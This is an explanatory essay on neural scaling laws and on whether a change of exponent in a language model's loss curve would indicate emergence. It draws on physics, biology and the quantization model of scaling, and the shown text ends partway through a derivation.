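# Whether a break in a scaling law would be evidence of emergence

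## What scaling laws and emergence mean

In machine learning, a *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a language model's error in predicting text to the model's size, the amount of text it trained on, or the computation used in training. Since 2020 researchers have found that this error falls smoothly enough as models grow for a developer to train some small models and forecast the error of a much larger one. *Emergence* is an older term from physics and the study of complex systems, where it means that a whole has properties its parts lack. McKenzie's survey *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of water, which is wet even though a single water molecule is not. In the early 2020s writers on language models began to use the word more narrowly, for an ability that small models lack and large ones suddenly show. Both ideas bear on whether a larger model is a better version of a smaller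 one or a different kind of system.

### Next-token training and pretraining loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of its training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability after the same text. This process repeats across billions or trillions of tokens.

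The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is zero when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is one half, and 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the starting point for most later work, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would receive a penalty of 10.8 nats for every prediction. *Pretraining loss* is the average of these penalties over text like the training text.

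No model can bring that average to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a sentence could continue with either of two words, and writers choose each half the time. The best possible forecast gives both words a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A worse model that gives one word 0.8 and the other 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916 nats. Of that, 0.693 comes from the text's unpredictability and 0.223 from the model's error.

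The same split works for text in general. The average loss equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the loss of a forecaster that knows the true probabilities, and the divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) concludes that a language model's loss falls towards the entropy as its predictions improve. That limit depends on the text and on how many earlier tokens the model can see, but not on the model's size.

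### The power law

As models grow, the part of the loss that comes from the model's error shrinks in a regular way. With training compute on the horizontal axis, the usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the *irreducible loss*, the floor that the loss approaches as models grow. A is a positive constant that sets the height of the curve. The *excess loss*, L − E, follows a *power law*, a relation of the form y = b·x^(−α). The *exponent* α sets how fast the excess loss falls.

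Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020) found that a power law plus a constant fitted the loss of models of images, video and mathematics. Developers now rely on this formula when they commit to very expensive training runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company fitted such a curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier laboratories still use almost nothing but one-variable compute laws to project their largest runs.

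If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Starting from an excess loss of 1 nat, three successive tenfold increases reduce it to 0.89, 0.79 and then 0.71 nats. Halving the excess loss requires 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

The starting point makes no difference. If compute rises from C to k·C, the new excess loss divided by the old one is

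A·(k·C)^(−α) / (A·C^(−α)) = k^(−α)

and C has cancelled. A tenfold increase removes the same 11% from a student's tiny model as from the largest model in the world. This property is *self-similarity*: any stretch of the curve, suitably rescaled, looks like any other stretch, and no size stands out as special. Radioactive decay makes a useful contrast. It follows an exponential curve, which has a built-in yardstick, the half-life. A power law has no such yardstick.

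Taking logarithms gives ln(L − E) = ln A − α·ln C, so the excess loss L − E is a straight line of slope −α when plotted against C on logarithmic axes. On the same axes, the total loss L is a curve that flattens as it nears E, even though α is constant.

The value 0.05 matches the compute exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, but they fitted the whole loss, with no floor. Fits that include a floor give a larger number (and the two lines of work differ for other reasons too). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the loss to model size N and number of training tokens D together:

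L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted this form to 240 of those runs, whose losses they read off a published graph, and got a ≈ 0.35 for size and b ≈ 0.37 for data. If a developer always divides compute between size and data in the best proportion, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to a law in compute alone with exponent ab/(a + b), about 0.18. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 0.66, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. The one-variable law therefore depends on how the developer divides the compute. Videau and colleagues found errors of several percent even in the two-variable formula when size and data are badly out of balance.

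Estimates of E need even more caution, because nobody observes it directly. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful value for language. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats per token, and Besiroglu and colleagues, using a subset of the same runs, put it at 1.82. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the 2022 work, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is excess above E. The two estimates of E differ by 0.12, which is about four-fifths of that excess, the quantity that the power law describes.

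Stronger models have lowered the upper bound on the floor, because the true floor cannot be higher than a loss that some model has achieved. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measures loss in bits per byte of text, and its best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638. The working value for the floor, 0.593, is an extrapolation. A constant in a good fit also doesn't have to be entropy. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress and then rebuild the internal activity of a language model. A large enough network could rebuild its input perfectly, so the floor ought to be zero, but the fits were substantially worse without a nonzero constant.

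### Loss and capability

Loss is an average over all text, while a capability is success at a particular task, such as adding two three-digit numbers or writing a program that passes its tests. A model can therefore get much better at a task with little change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.1. Its probability for the right answer rises from about 5% to about 90%, so it has more or less learned to add. This lowers the average loss by only about 0.0003 nats, which is too little to notice on a graph.

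OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 show the difference. OpenAI predicted the loss with a single curve. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted separate power laws to the logarithm of the pass rate. The predictions were largely accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. So a capability can be predicted with enough preparation. Others were harder to predict. On a task named Hindsight Neglect, performance had declined as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes progress as generally smooth in predicting text and choppier on individual tasks.

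### Two senses of emergence

In machine learning, "emergence" usually means a *sudden ability*, one on which smaller models score near chance and larger models score well above it. Wei and colleagues made this usage standard in 2022. It is a claim about test scores, so one can check it without looking inside the model.

In complexity science, emergence means a *reorganisation* of a system's internal structure that allows a new, shorter description which still predicts the system's behaviour. The classic source is the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws, because large collections of particles behave in ways that simple extrapolation from a few particles would not predict.

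His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it spends equally long on each side. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. Nobody has observed flipping at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, though in theory it would eventually happen. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, stays left- or right-handed permanently, so a chemist predicting its behaviour has to treat its handedness as fixed. Physicists call this broken symmetry, because the sugar lacks a symmetry that the underlying laws still have. The same fundamental laws apply to ammonia and sugar, but the useful description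 is different.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluids to show why a shorter description is useful. A litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and a full microscopic description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for momentum. Fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities, such as density, pressure and velocity at each place, and predicts their later values from their present ones. A description like this, which uses a few large-scale variables and leaves out the microscopic detail but can still predict, is called a *coarse-grained description*. Keeping a description predictive is harder than shortening it, since tracking one molecule and ignoring the rest would also make it shorter but wouldn't help forecast the wind.

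The machine-learning sense of emergence comes from Anderson's. According to CSET, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took from Anderson's essay the idea that quantitative increases can produce qualitative change, and Wei and colleagues then drew on Steinhardt. The emphasis moved from the new description to the surprise, but abruptness was not essential to the older idea. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty and observes that nobody has established discontinuity or unpredictability as either necessary or sufficient for it. He also counts scale-free behaviour, with its power laws, among the properties that can emerge in some systems, so a smooth power law shouldn't be taken as proof that nothing has emerged.

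### Three horizontal axes

Evidence about emergence in language models is usually a graph of loss or a test score against one of three quantities. A jump means something different for each quantity.

On a graph of *scale across models*, each point is a separate, finished model. The roughly 400 models of Hoffmann and colleagues, which range from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, form such a graph. The compute law above also describes scale across models.

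A graph of *training steps within one run* follows a single model as it learns. Loss also falls along a regular curve here, but Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.76 for training steps, against 0.076 for model size. A half-trained model is also a poor substitute for a finished one that saw the same amount of text. Training normally makes smaller adjustments over time, on a set schedule, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss midway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ended at that point. A sudden drop during a run therefore shows that the model learned something quickly, but not whether larger models differ in kind from smaller ones.

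*Calendar time* puts the date on the axis. In forecasting competitions that Steinhardt ran, the 2021 forecasts badly underestimated test scores for 2022, but the 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Dates mix scale with everything else that changes from year to year, including data, training methods and prompting, so scores can jump between years without a break in any scaling law. CSET gives the example of asking a model to think step by step, which can make it much better at mathematics with no further training.

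A *break* in a scaling law is a lasting departure from the fitted law at some scale, such as a change of exponent. On logarithmic axes, where excess loss follows a straight line, a change of exponent would change the line's slope. While the line stays straight, each tenfold increase in compute reduces excess loss by the same proportion, and nothing in the curve distinguishes one kind of model from another. A break would single out a particular scale, which is why Krakauer and colleagues list the breaking of scaling among the possible evidence for emergence. Can a network reorganise without a break in its scaling law, would a break be enough to show that it had reorganised, and what else would an investigator need to find?

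## The argument that a scaling law must break first

The argument that a scaling law must break first comes from a short passage by Krakauer and colleagues, who were responding to how machine-learning researchers use the word "emergence". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the sudden appearance of an ability as models or data grow. Krakauer and colleagues object that a jump in a test score may have nothing to do with reorganisation inside the network. They would take several other signs more seriously, including a broken scaling law.

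### The argument, step by step

The passage is only a few sentences long, so this reconstruction fills in some steps. The argument starts from *allometric scaling*, biologists' term for how a trait such as metabolic rate changes with body size. Many of these relations are power laws. Because a power law has the same form at every size, it is a natural description of a system that grows by adding more of the same. Krakauer and colleagues treat the power law as the baseline for judging any claim that the system has changed in kind.

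The next step in the argument is that if the organisation of a system's parts determines the exponent, then a change in that organisation should change the exponent.

Krakauer and colleagues also set a condition on where the exponent changes. They want different exponents at different system sizes "where this scale is not set externally", but they don't elaborate. Presumably they want to exclude bends caused by an outside limit. For example, if a developer ran out of fresh text at a certain model size and had to repeat old text, the loss might start to fall more slowly. The size at which this happened would reflect the supply of text and reveal little about the network.

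So a change of exponent, at a size the system itself determines, is a sign of reorganisation. The strict version of the argument also requires that reorganisation always changes the exponent. It then follows that nothing has emerged as long as the law holds.

For language models, the weakest step in the argument is the link between the exponent and the network's organisation. If the exponent came from the statistics of the training text, such as how quickly facts and constructions become rarer, a network could reorganise several times and keep the same exponent. Pretraining loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so many small reorganisations at different network sizes could average out to one smooth curve.

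### What counts as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and write that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. *Scaling.* Adding more generic parts produces a new internal organisation, which a new and shorter description can capture.
2. *Criticality.* The system changes rapidly or discontinuously as a control variable changes, as water does at its boiling point, and the new organisation permits a new description.
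3. *Compression.* The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. *Novel bases.* The system finds a small internal "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to encode regularities.
5. *Generalisation.* Capabilities that arose from one task help with different tasks.

Even the scaling condition requires a new organisation, with no mention of a new exponent. The authors treat a coarse-grained description as indispensable.

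Trained systems complicate the argument. Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage across it. Nobody designed or trained the silicon and oxygen atoms to do this, and the effect comes from how they interact in bulk. Krakauer and colleagues call this *knowledge-out* emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are *knowledge-in* systems. They take in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment, and evolution or learning adjusts their components individually.

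In a knowledge-in system, "trained" or "learned" may be enough to explain a new ability. If extensive training has in effect programmed the ability into the network, the authors would hardly call it emergent. They give the example of a program that works only when it is complete, so its performance jumps when someone adds the final control loop, but the jump doesn't make the result emergent.

Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, as in the paper's example of flocking birds. Evolution has shaped each bird's tendency to keep its distance, match its neighbours' direction and stay with the group, and together these habits produce a flock that avoids obstacles as a unit. Showing that this is emergence requires evidence of the local rules as well as the global pattern. Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to language models, arguing that outside behaviour alone cannot establish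 that a network has entered a new phase. This is a problem for the argument about breaks, because pretraining loss is also outside behaviour. A kink in the loss curve would be a good reason to look inside the network, but by their own standard it would not establish a new phase without that internal evidence.

The condition about external scales also fits knowledge-in systems badly. If models above a certain size learned to track what each character in a story knows, and the exponent changed at that size, the size would depend partly on how common such stories were in the training text. The environment would then have helped to set the scale, so a literal reading of the condition would exclude exactly the kind of case it should include.

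### Necessary, sufficient or merely evidence

Someone who says that a break matters for emergence could mean that emergence never happens without a break, that a break always indicates emergence, or just that a break makes emergence more likely. The paper supports only the last claim.

Krakauer and colleagues write that evidence for emergence "could include" the breaking of scaling, which they list alongside novel bases and new internal models. They also discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in a board game, as a possible case of emergence that involved no scaling. Their remark that emergence has "no requirement for discontinuity" also counts against requiring a break, but not decisively. A loss curve can change slope without a jump in the loss, so someone could accept the remark and still require a change of exponent.

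The strict reading, that a break is necessary for emergence, therefore goes beyond their text. It is still worth testing because it would give researchers a definite rule against claiming emergence while the line stays straight.

Fluids, the standard example of emergence, are a problem for that rule. The number of molecules in a small region of air fluctuates as they move in and out. If the region contains N molecules on average and the gas is dilute, the typical fluctuation is a fraction N^(−1/2) of that average, which is 10% for 100 molecules, 0.1% for a million and one part in a million for 10^12. Density is therefore too erratic to be much use in the smallest of these regions, but steady enough in the largest for fluid dynamics to work with. A coarse-grained description becomes usable as N grows, even though the fluctuations follow the same power law, with the same exponent, throughout.

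A defender of the strict reading can reply with the example of drag on a tiny sphere moving slowly through air. When the sphere is much smaller than the average distance a molecule travels between collisions (roughly 70 nanometres at ordinary pressure), the drag grows as the square of its radius. When the sphere is much larger than that distance, the air acts on it as a fluid and the drag grows in proportion to its radius. The exponent changes from 2 to 1 at a length set by the gas itself, which is also where the fluid description takes over.

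Both results are correct. The same emergence breaks the scaling law for drag but not the one for density fluctuations. Anyone who claims that emergence requires a break therefore has to specify which quantity's scaling law must break, and explain why that quantity should be the pretraining loss in a language model.

The claim that a break is sufficient for emergence is also weak, because a shortage of training text could cause one. In double descent, test loss falls, rises and falls again as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues themselves reject this proposed example of emergence because simple regressions can show the same pattern.

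### Body size and metabolic rate

Krakauer and colleagues cite *The Scales That Limit* (Kempes, Koehl and West, 2019), a work on the physical limits of organisms, for the idea of a break at an internal scale. Kempes, Koehl and West observe that power laws often hold across a wide range of sizes among organisms that share a body plan. They explain this by supposing that one or a few physical constraints dominate across that range. Natural selection finds the best workable design at each size, and these designs together trace out the scaling law. Eventually the constraint becomes so severe that the body plan stops working. A good theory of a scaling law should therefore also predict the smallest and largest sizes at which the body plan can work.

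Their simplest example is a spherical bacterium that feeds on molecules diffusing to its surface. The supply can rise at most in proportion to the cell's radius, while the amount it needs to build and maintain its contents rises with the cube of the radius. With the values they use, the need overtakes the supply at a radius of about 2.7 micrometres, and growth stops. A larger organism would have to obtain or use food differently.

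This is probably the kind of scale that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, but it still depends on the environment. If we ignore the resources the cell's uptake machinery needs, the maximum radius in the model is proportional to the square root of the nutrient concentration, so quadrupling the concentration would double the radius. So "not set externally" can't sensibly mean "independent of the environment". It would be better to ask whether the system's organisation explains why the change comes at that size in a given environment.

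The theory of Kempes and his co-authors explains why an old law should fail, but it doesn't model how a new body plan arises. Whether a new body plan then brings a new exponent has to be settled with data. The best-known data come from DeLong, Okie and colleagues (2010), in *Shifts in metabolic scaling, production, and efficiency across major evolutionary transitions*. They compared prokaryotes (here bacteria, whose cells have no nucleus), protists (single-celled organisms with a nucleus) and small aquatic animals. Body masses across the three groups spanned about 16 orders of magnitude. They adjusted all metabolic rates to 20 °C and analysed active, fed organisms separately from inactive or starved ones. The paper is also a chapter of Okie's dissertation, *Allometric scaling and metabolic ecology of microorganisms and major evolutionary transitions* (2011).

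Metabolic rate rises with mass, so the exponents here are positive. The ranges cover both physiological states, and the last column gives the average biomass that organisms produce per joule of energy.

| Group | Exponent | Effect of doubling body mass on metabolic rate | Biomass produced (grams per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 1.7–2.0 | 3.2 to 4 times as high | 0.0023 |
| Protists | 1.0–1.1 | 2 to 2.1 times as high | 0.00092 |
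| Small animals | 0.76–0.79 | about 1.7 times as high | 0.00016 |

Many biologists had thought that Kleiber's law, an exponent of about 3/4 found in birds and mammals in the 1930s, applied to all organisms. DeLong and colleagues concluded that it does not extend to single-celled organisms, and they proposed a reason for each exponent. Larger bacteria have more genes, so they can make more kinds of enzyme and extract more energy from their food. But bacteria produce their chemical fuel, ATP, at the cell membrane, where space eventually runs short. Protists produce it in mitochondria, compartments inside the cell whose total volume can grow with the cell. Large animals distribute supplies through branching vessels, and the geometry of those networks lowers the exponent.

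If this account is right, biology fits the argument, because exponents there reflect different ways of organising a body and changes come when an old arrangement reaches its limit. DeLong and colleagues present the account as a set of hypotheses, with some support. In bacteria, for instance, the number of genes increases with cell size, with an exponent of 0.35.

The match between exponents and body plans is looser than the table suggests. A single power law fitted to all the organisms accounts for most of the variation. Three separate lines fit significantly better (p < 0.0001), but the difference between protists and animals only just reaches significance (p = 0.05). The researchers also knew which group each organism belonged to before they fitted a line to each group. Someone studying language models has no such labels and would have to find the groups from the curve.

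The prokaryote exponent is the most striking number in the table and perhaps the least secure. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, object that the bacterial cell sizes did not come from the same experiments as the metabolic rates. They hold that most life forms keep their energy use per unit volume within universal limits, which would put the exponent across life as a whole near 1. The exponent also depends on the choice of regression. DeLong and colleagues used a method that divides the ordinary slope by the correlation coefficient, so it steepens a line more when the points are more scattered. This corrects for errors in body mass, which make ordinary slopes too shallow, but the correction may be too large when the scatter has other causes.

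They also expect the smallest animals to scale almost linearly, like protists, with the exponent falling only as bodies grow large enough to need vessels and skeletons. If so, the move from one cell to many, one of the clearest reorganisations in biology, did not change the exponent straight away. Efficiency, measured as biomass produced per joule, shows no trend with size within any of the groups but drops from one group to the next. On a graph, this would be a change of level with no change of slope, so a search for new exponents alone would miss it.

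Exponents can also change without a change in body plan. *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals* gives exponents above 3/4 for fishes, amphibians and reptiles, although all of these are vertebrates. In bacteria, according to *Scaling of Protein Function across the Tree of Life*, the number of proteins involved in energy production at first rises with an exponent of about 1.34 as the total number of proteins grows, and the exponent then settles at 0.98. The uncertainty of 0.28 on the higher value makes the size of this change doubtful. *Linking scaling laws* (Hatton 2019) treats metabolism as flexible because its exponent depends on many factors, including temperature and the range of masses in the sample.

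Okie describes some ways this flexibility could arise. A cell that keeps the same smooth shape as it grows has a surface area proportional to its volume to the power 2/3. A cell can raise that exponent, and perhaps the exponent of its metabolic rate, by folding its membrane, flattening itself or moving surfaces inside as it grows. Moving energy production into mitochondria counts as reorganisation, but gradual flattening probably does not, because the same description fits the cell before and after. So a biologist who found an unexpected change of exponent would have reason to suspect a change of body plan, but would have to examine the organisms to confirm it.

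### Power laws at a critical point

A different objection, from physics, is that a power law can itself be a sign of collective order. In hot iron, the atoms' magnetic moments point in all directions and cancel out. As the iron cools through a critical temperature, they begin to align and the whole piece becomes magnetic. This is a change in kind, yet just below the critical temperature the magnetisation is proportional to a power of the difference between that temperature and the iron's own.

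Krakauer and colleagues anticipate this point. They distinguish allometric scaling from the power law that an *order parameter* follows near a phase transition, and they use only allometric scaling as a baseline. An order parameter is a quantity, such as magnetisation, that measures how ordered a system is. The power law for a magnet is usually plotted against distance from the critical temperature, whereas allometric scaling is usually plotted against size. A language model's scaling law is plotted against size, data or compute, so it looks allometric.

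That test is not reliable, because critical points also produce power laws in size. The two-dimensional Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, is a square grid of N sites. Each site points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. Physicists can ask how strongly the grid as a whole is magnetised, ignoring direction, as N grows:

- Far above the critical temperature, the sites are almost independent and mostly cancel, so magnetisation per site falls as N^(−1/2).
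- At the critical temperature, patches of aligned sites exist at every scale, and magnetisation per site falls as N^(−1/16).
- Below the critical temperature, most sites agree and magnetisation per site settles at a constant.

When a grid has ten times as many sites, its magnetisation per site is 68% lower if it is hot and 13% lower if it is at the critical point. Both relationships are straight lines on logarithmic axes, although the hot grid has no large-scale order and the critical grid has order forming across all distances. A physicist can tell them apart because theory predicts the exponent in each case, but no comparable theory of neural networks is generally accepted. The critical exponent of 1/16, or 0.0625, is close to the 0.05 of the early compute law for language models, but without a theory connecting them, the resemblance is not evidence that the two are related.

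There is still some reason to side with Krakauer and colleagues. A critical power law normally needs careful tuning. If the temperature is slightly off, a large enough grid will depart from the law. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended across a factor of up to 10,000 in compute, and nobody had to hold a dial at a critical value. (Some systems do drive themselves to a critical point, so this is not conclusive.)

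Krakauer and colleagues note that "scale" is unlike temperature. It stands for a vast number of interdependent parameters and pieces of text, so a jump on a graph of scores may have little in common with water boiling. But if researchers don't know what sort of variable scale is, they also can't be sure what sort of power law the loss follows. Krakauer and colleagues find a result by Guth and Ménard more persuasive than double descent. In that result, a pattern in the network's weights changes from exponential to scale-free, so a power law appears together with the reorganisation. It is sensible to assume by default that a straight line means no reorganisation, but nobody has yet shown this for language models.

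### Whether the claim can fail

A good test of emergence should be able to come out negative. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that a model's loss falls as a power law in training compute. The strong hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls.

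They judge the weak hypothesis easy to falsify, for example by showing that loss stops falling as compute grows. They also find it uninteresting by itself, because researchers and philosophers care about loss mainly for its supposed connection with abilities. The strong hypothesis is interesting, but it does not predict which ability will appear or when. Its supporters include unpredictability in the definition of emergence, so the hypothesis claims only that ever larger models may lead to new abilities, which no result could refute.

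Tying emergence to a break produces a testable claim, at least on the strict reading. On that reading, a network cannot reorganise internally along a straight stretch of the loss curve, so finding such a reorganisation would refute it.

A break in a scaling law would not necessarily indicate emergence. If loss stopped improving, as some sceptics of language models expect, that would be a break and the weak hypothesis would be false, but few people would take it as a sign that a new kind of system had emerged. Anyone claiming emergence therefore needs to specify beforehand what sort of break to expect, roughly where, and what should change inside the network at the same point. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for this kind of precision about abilities and recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before running the experiment.

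Their criticism is weaker against emergence in the complexity-science sense, which doesn't require surprise. A network's reorganisation is just as real if a researcher can predict it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also describe the *compression hypothesis*, which is hard to reconcile with the strict reading. Many researchers believe that a model can't keep improving its predictions of unseen text by memorising patterns, and that it has to form compact summaries of the process that produced the text, perhaps even something like a simulation of it. If so, gradual reorganisation would appear from outside as a steady fall in loss, and a rule of waiting for a break would miss it. The hypothesis is far from established. Researchers have found internal representations of a game board and of relations between colours, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that there has been little work on whether a network's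 functional capacity changes during training.

### How much a break should change one's mind

If a break is evidence and not proof, its strength depends on how much more often breaks occur with reorganisation than without it. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a family of models reorganises somewhere in the range of sizes under study. Suppose also that the chance of a break is 60% if the models reorganise and 30% if they don't.

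Out of 1,000 such families, 100 would reorganise, and 60 of those would show a break. Of the 900 that would not reorganise, 270 would also show a break. Reorganisation would therefore accompany 60 of the 330 breaks, so seeing a break raises the probability of reorganisation from 10% to about 18%. Of the 670 families with no break, 40 would reorganise, so seeing no break lowers the probability to about 6%.

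The *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so a break doubles the odds of reorganisation from 1:9 to 2:9. The strict reading replaces the 0.6 with 1, which the density of air gives reason to doubt, and an unbroken law would then rule out reorganisation. Treating a break as sufficient replaces the 0.3 with 0, so that a single break would prove reorganisation, but a shortage of training text is a reason to doubt that the value is 0.

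A break would need a likelihood ratio of 9 to move the same person from 10% to 50%. If the probability of a break with reorganisation stayed at 0.6, the probability of a break without it would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.07. Most of the effort would therefore go into ruling out other causes of bends in loss curves.

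## How many sudden changes can add up to a smooth power law

Several groups of researchers have modelled learning with every change being sudden, and calculated that the average loss is still smooth. This counts against the strict reading, on which a network cannot reorganise while its loss stays on a straight line.

### The quantization model

The best-known model of this kind comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers. They call these skills *quanta*, after Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete packets. The model makes three assumptions:

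1. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one and some more.
3. How often text calls for a skill follows a power law in the skill's rank.

The simplest version adds that each token depends on at most one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, Δ, whatever the skill. If we number the skills from the most common, the share of tokens that need skill k is

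p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.5, text calls for skill 4 an eighth as often as skill 1, and for skill 100 a thousandth as often.

A network with the first n skills still has an extra loss of Δ on every token that needs a later one. Its excess loss is therefore

L_n − E = Δ·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (Δ/(αZ))·n^(−α)

The last step replaces the sum with the area under the curve x^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α. So the excess loss follows a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the network learned each skill suddenly. With α = 0.5, a network must learn four times as many skills to halve its excess loss.

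Deriving a scaling law from the skills requires one more assumption for each resource, parameters and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose that a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn is skill n, where D·p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

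With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for model size and 0.33 for data. Data has the smaller exponent because each new skill is rarer than the last, so finding enough examples of it takes more text. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, training steps have the same exponent as data.

### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues built a toy task, *multitask sparse parity*, to match their assumptions. Each input is a string of 100 zeros and ones, with a label that picks one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must output whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even, and it must learn those positions from examples. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following the power law above with α = 0.4. On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the total loss fell smoothly, roughly as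 a power law, as network size, training steps and data increased.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of open models from EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens. Average loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083 across six models. They excluded the seventh and largest model, which did not fit the trend. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theoretical model predicts when a single skill decides the answer, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

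The model can accommodate those gradual improvements if most predictions draw on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp drop can be attributed to one skill and a gradual decline to many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

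They also tried to find the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same internal mechanisms to predict them. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

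If the hypothesis is right, group size should fall with rank along a line of slope −1.083 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so any α from about 0.04 to 0.44 would fit the measurement, which makes this a weak test. On the toy task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

A harder test is to predict one exponent from another. The first prediction in the table uses the α that the researchers built into the toy task. The other three come from putting the size exponent for each set of models into the formula α/(α+1).

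| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task, α = 0.4 | Training steps | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Pythia | Training steps | 0.08 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Training steps | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | Training tokens | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The model's predictions are inaccurate here. On the toy task, networks learned the rare subtasks sooner than the model assumes, in a time proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), but correcting for this raises the prediction to only about 0.35. Of the two results for training steps in language models, one is above its prediction and the other is below, probably in part because the researchers fitted their curves differently. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) concludes that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for steps. It proposes a "Domino"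 model, in which the exponents for steps and size are equal, but doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

So the quantization model is a doubtful explanation of real networks' exponents. It is still useful against the strict reading, because one consistent example of sudden changes adding up to a smooth curve shows that a smooth curve doesn't rule out sudden changes.

### How much one skill changes the average

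Learning skill n removes Δ·p_n from an excess loss of about (Δ/(αZ))·n^(−α). Dividing the first by the second, Δ and Z cancel, and the fraction removed is

n^(−(α+1)) / (n^(−α)/α) = α/n

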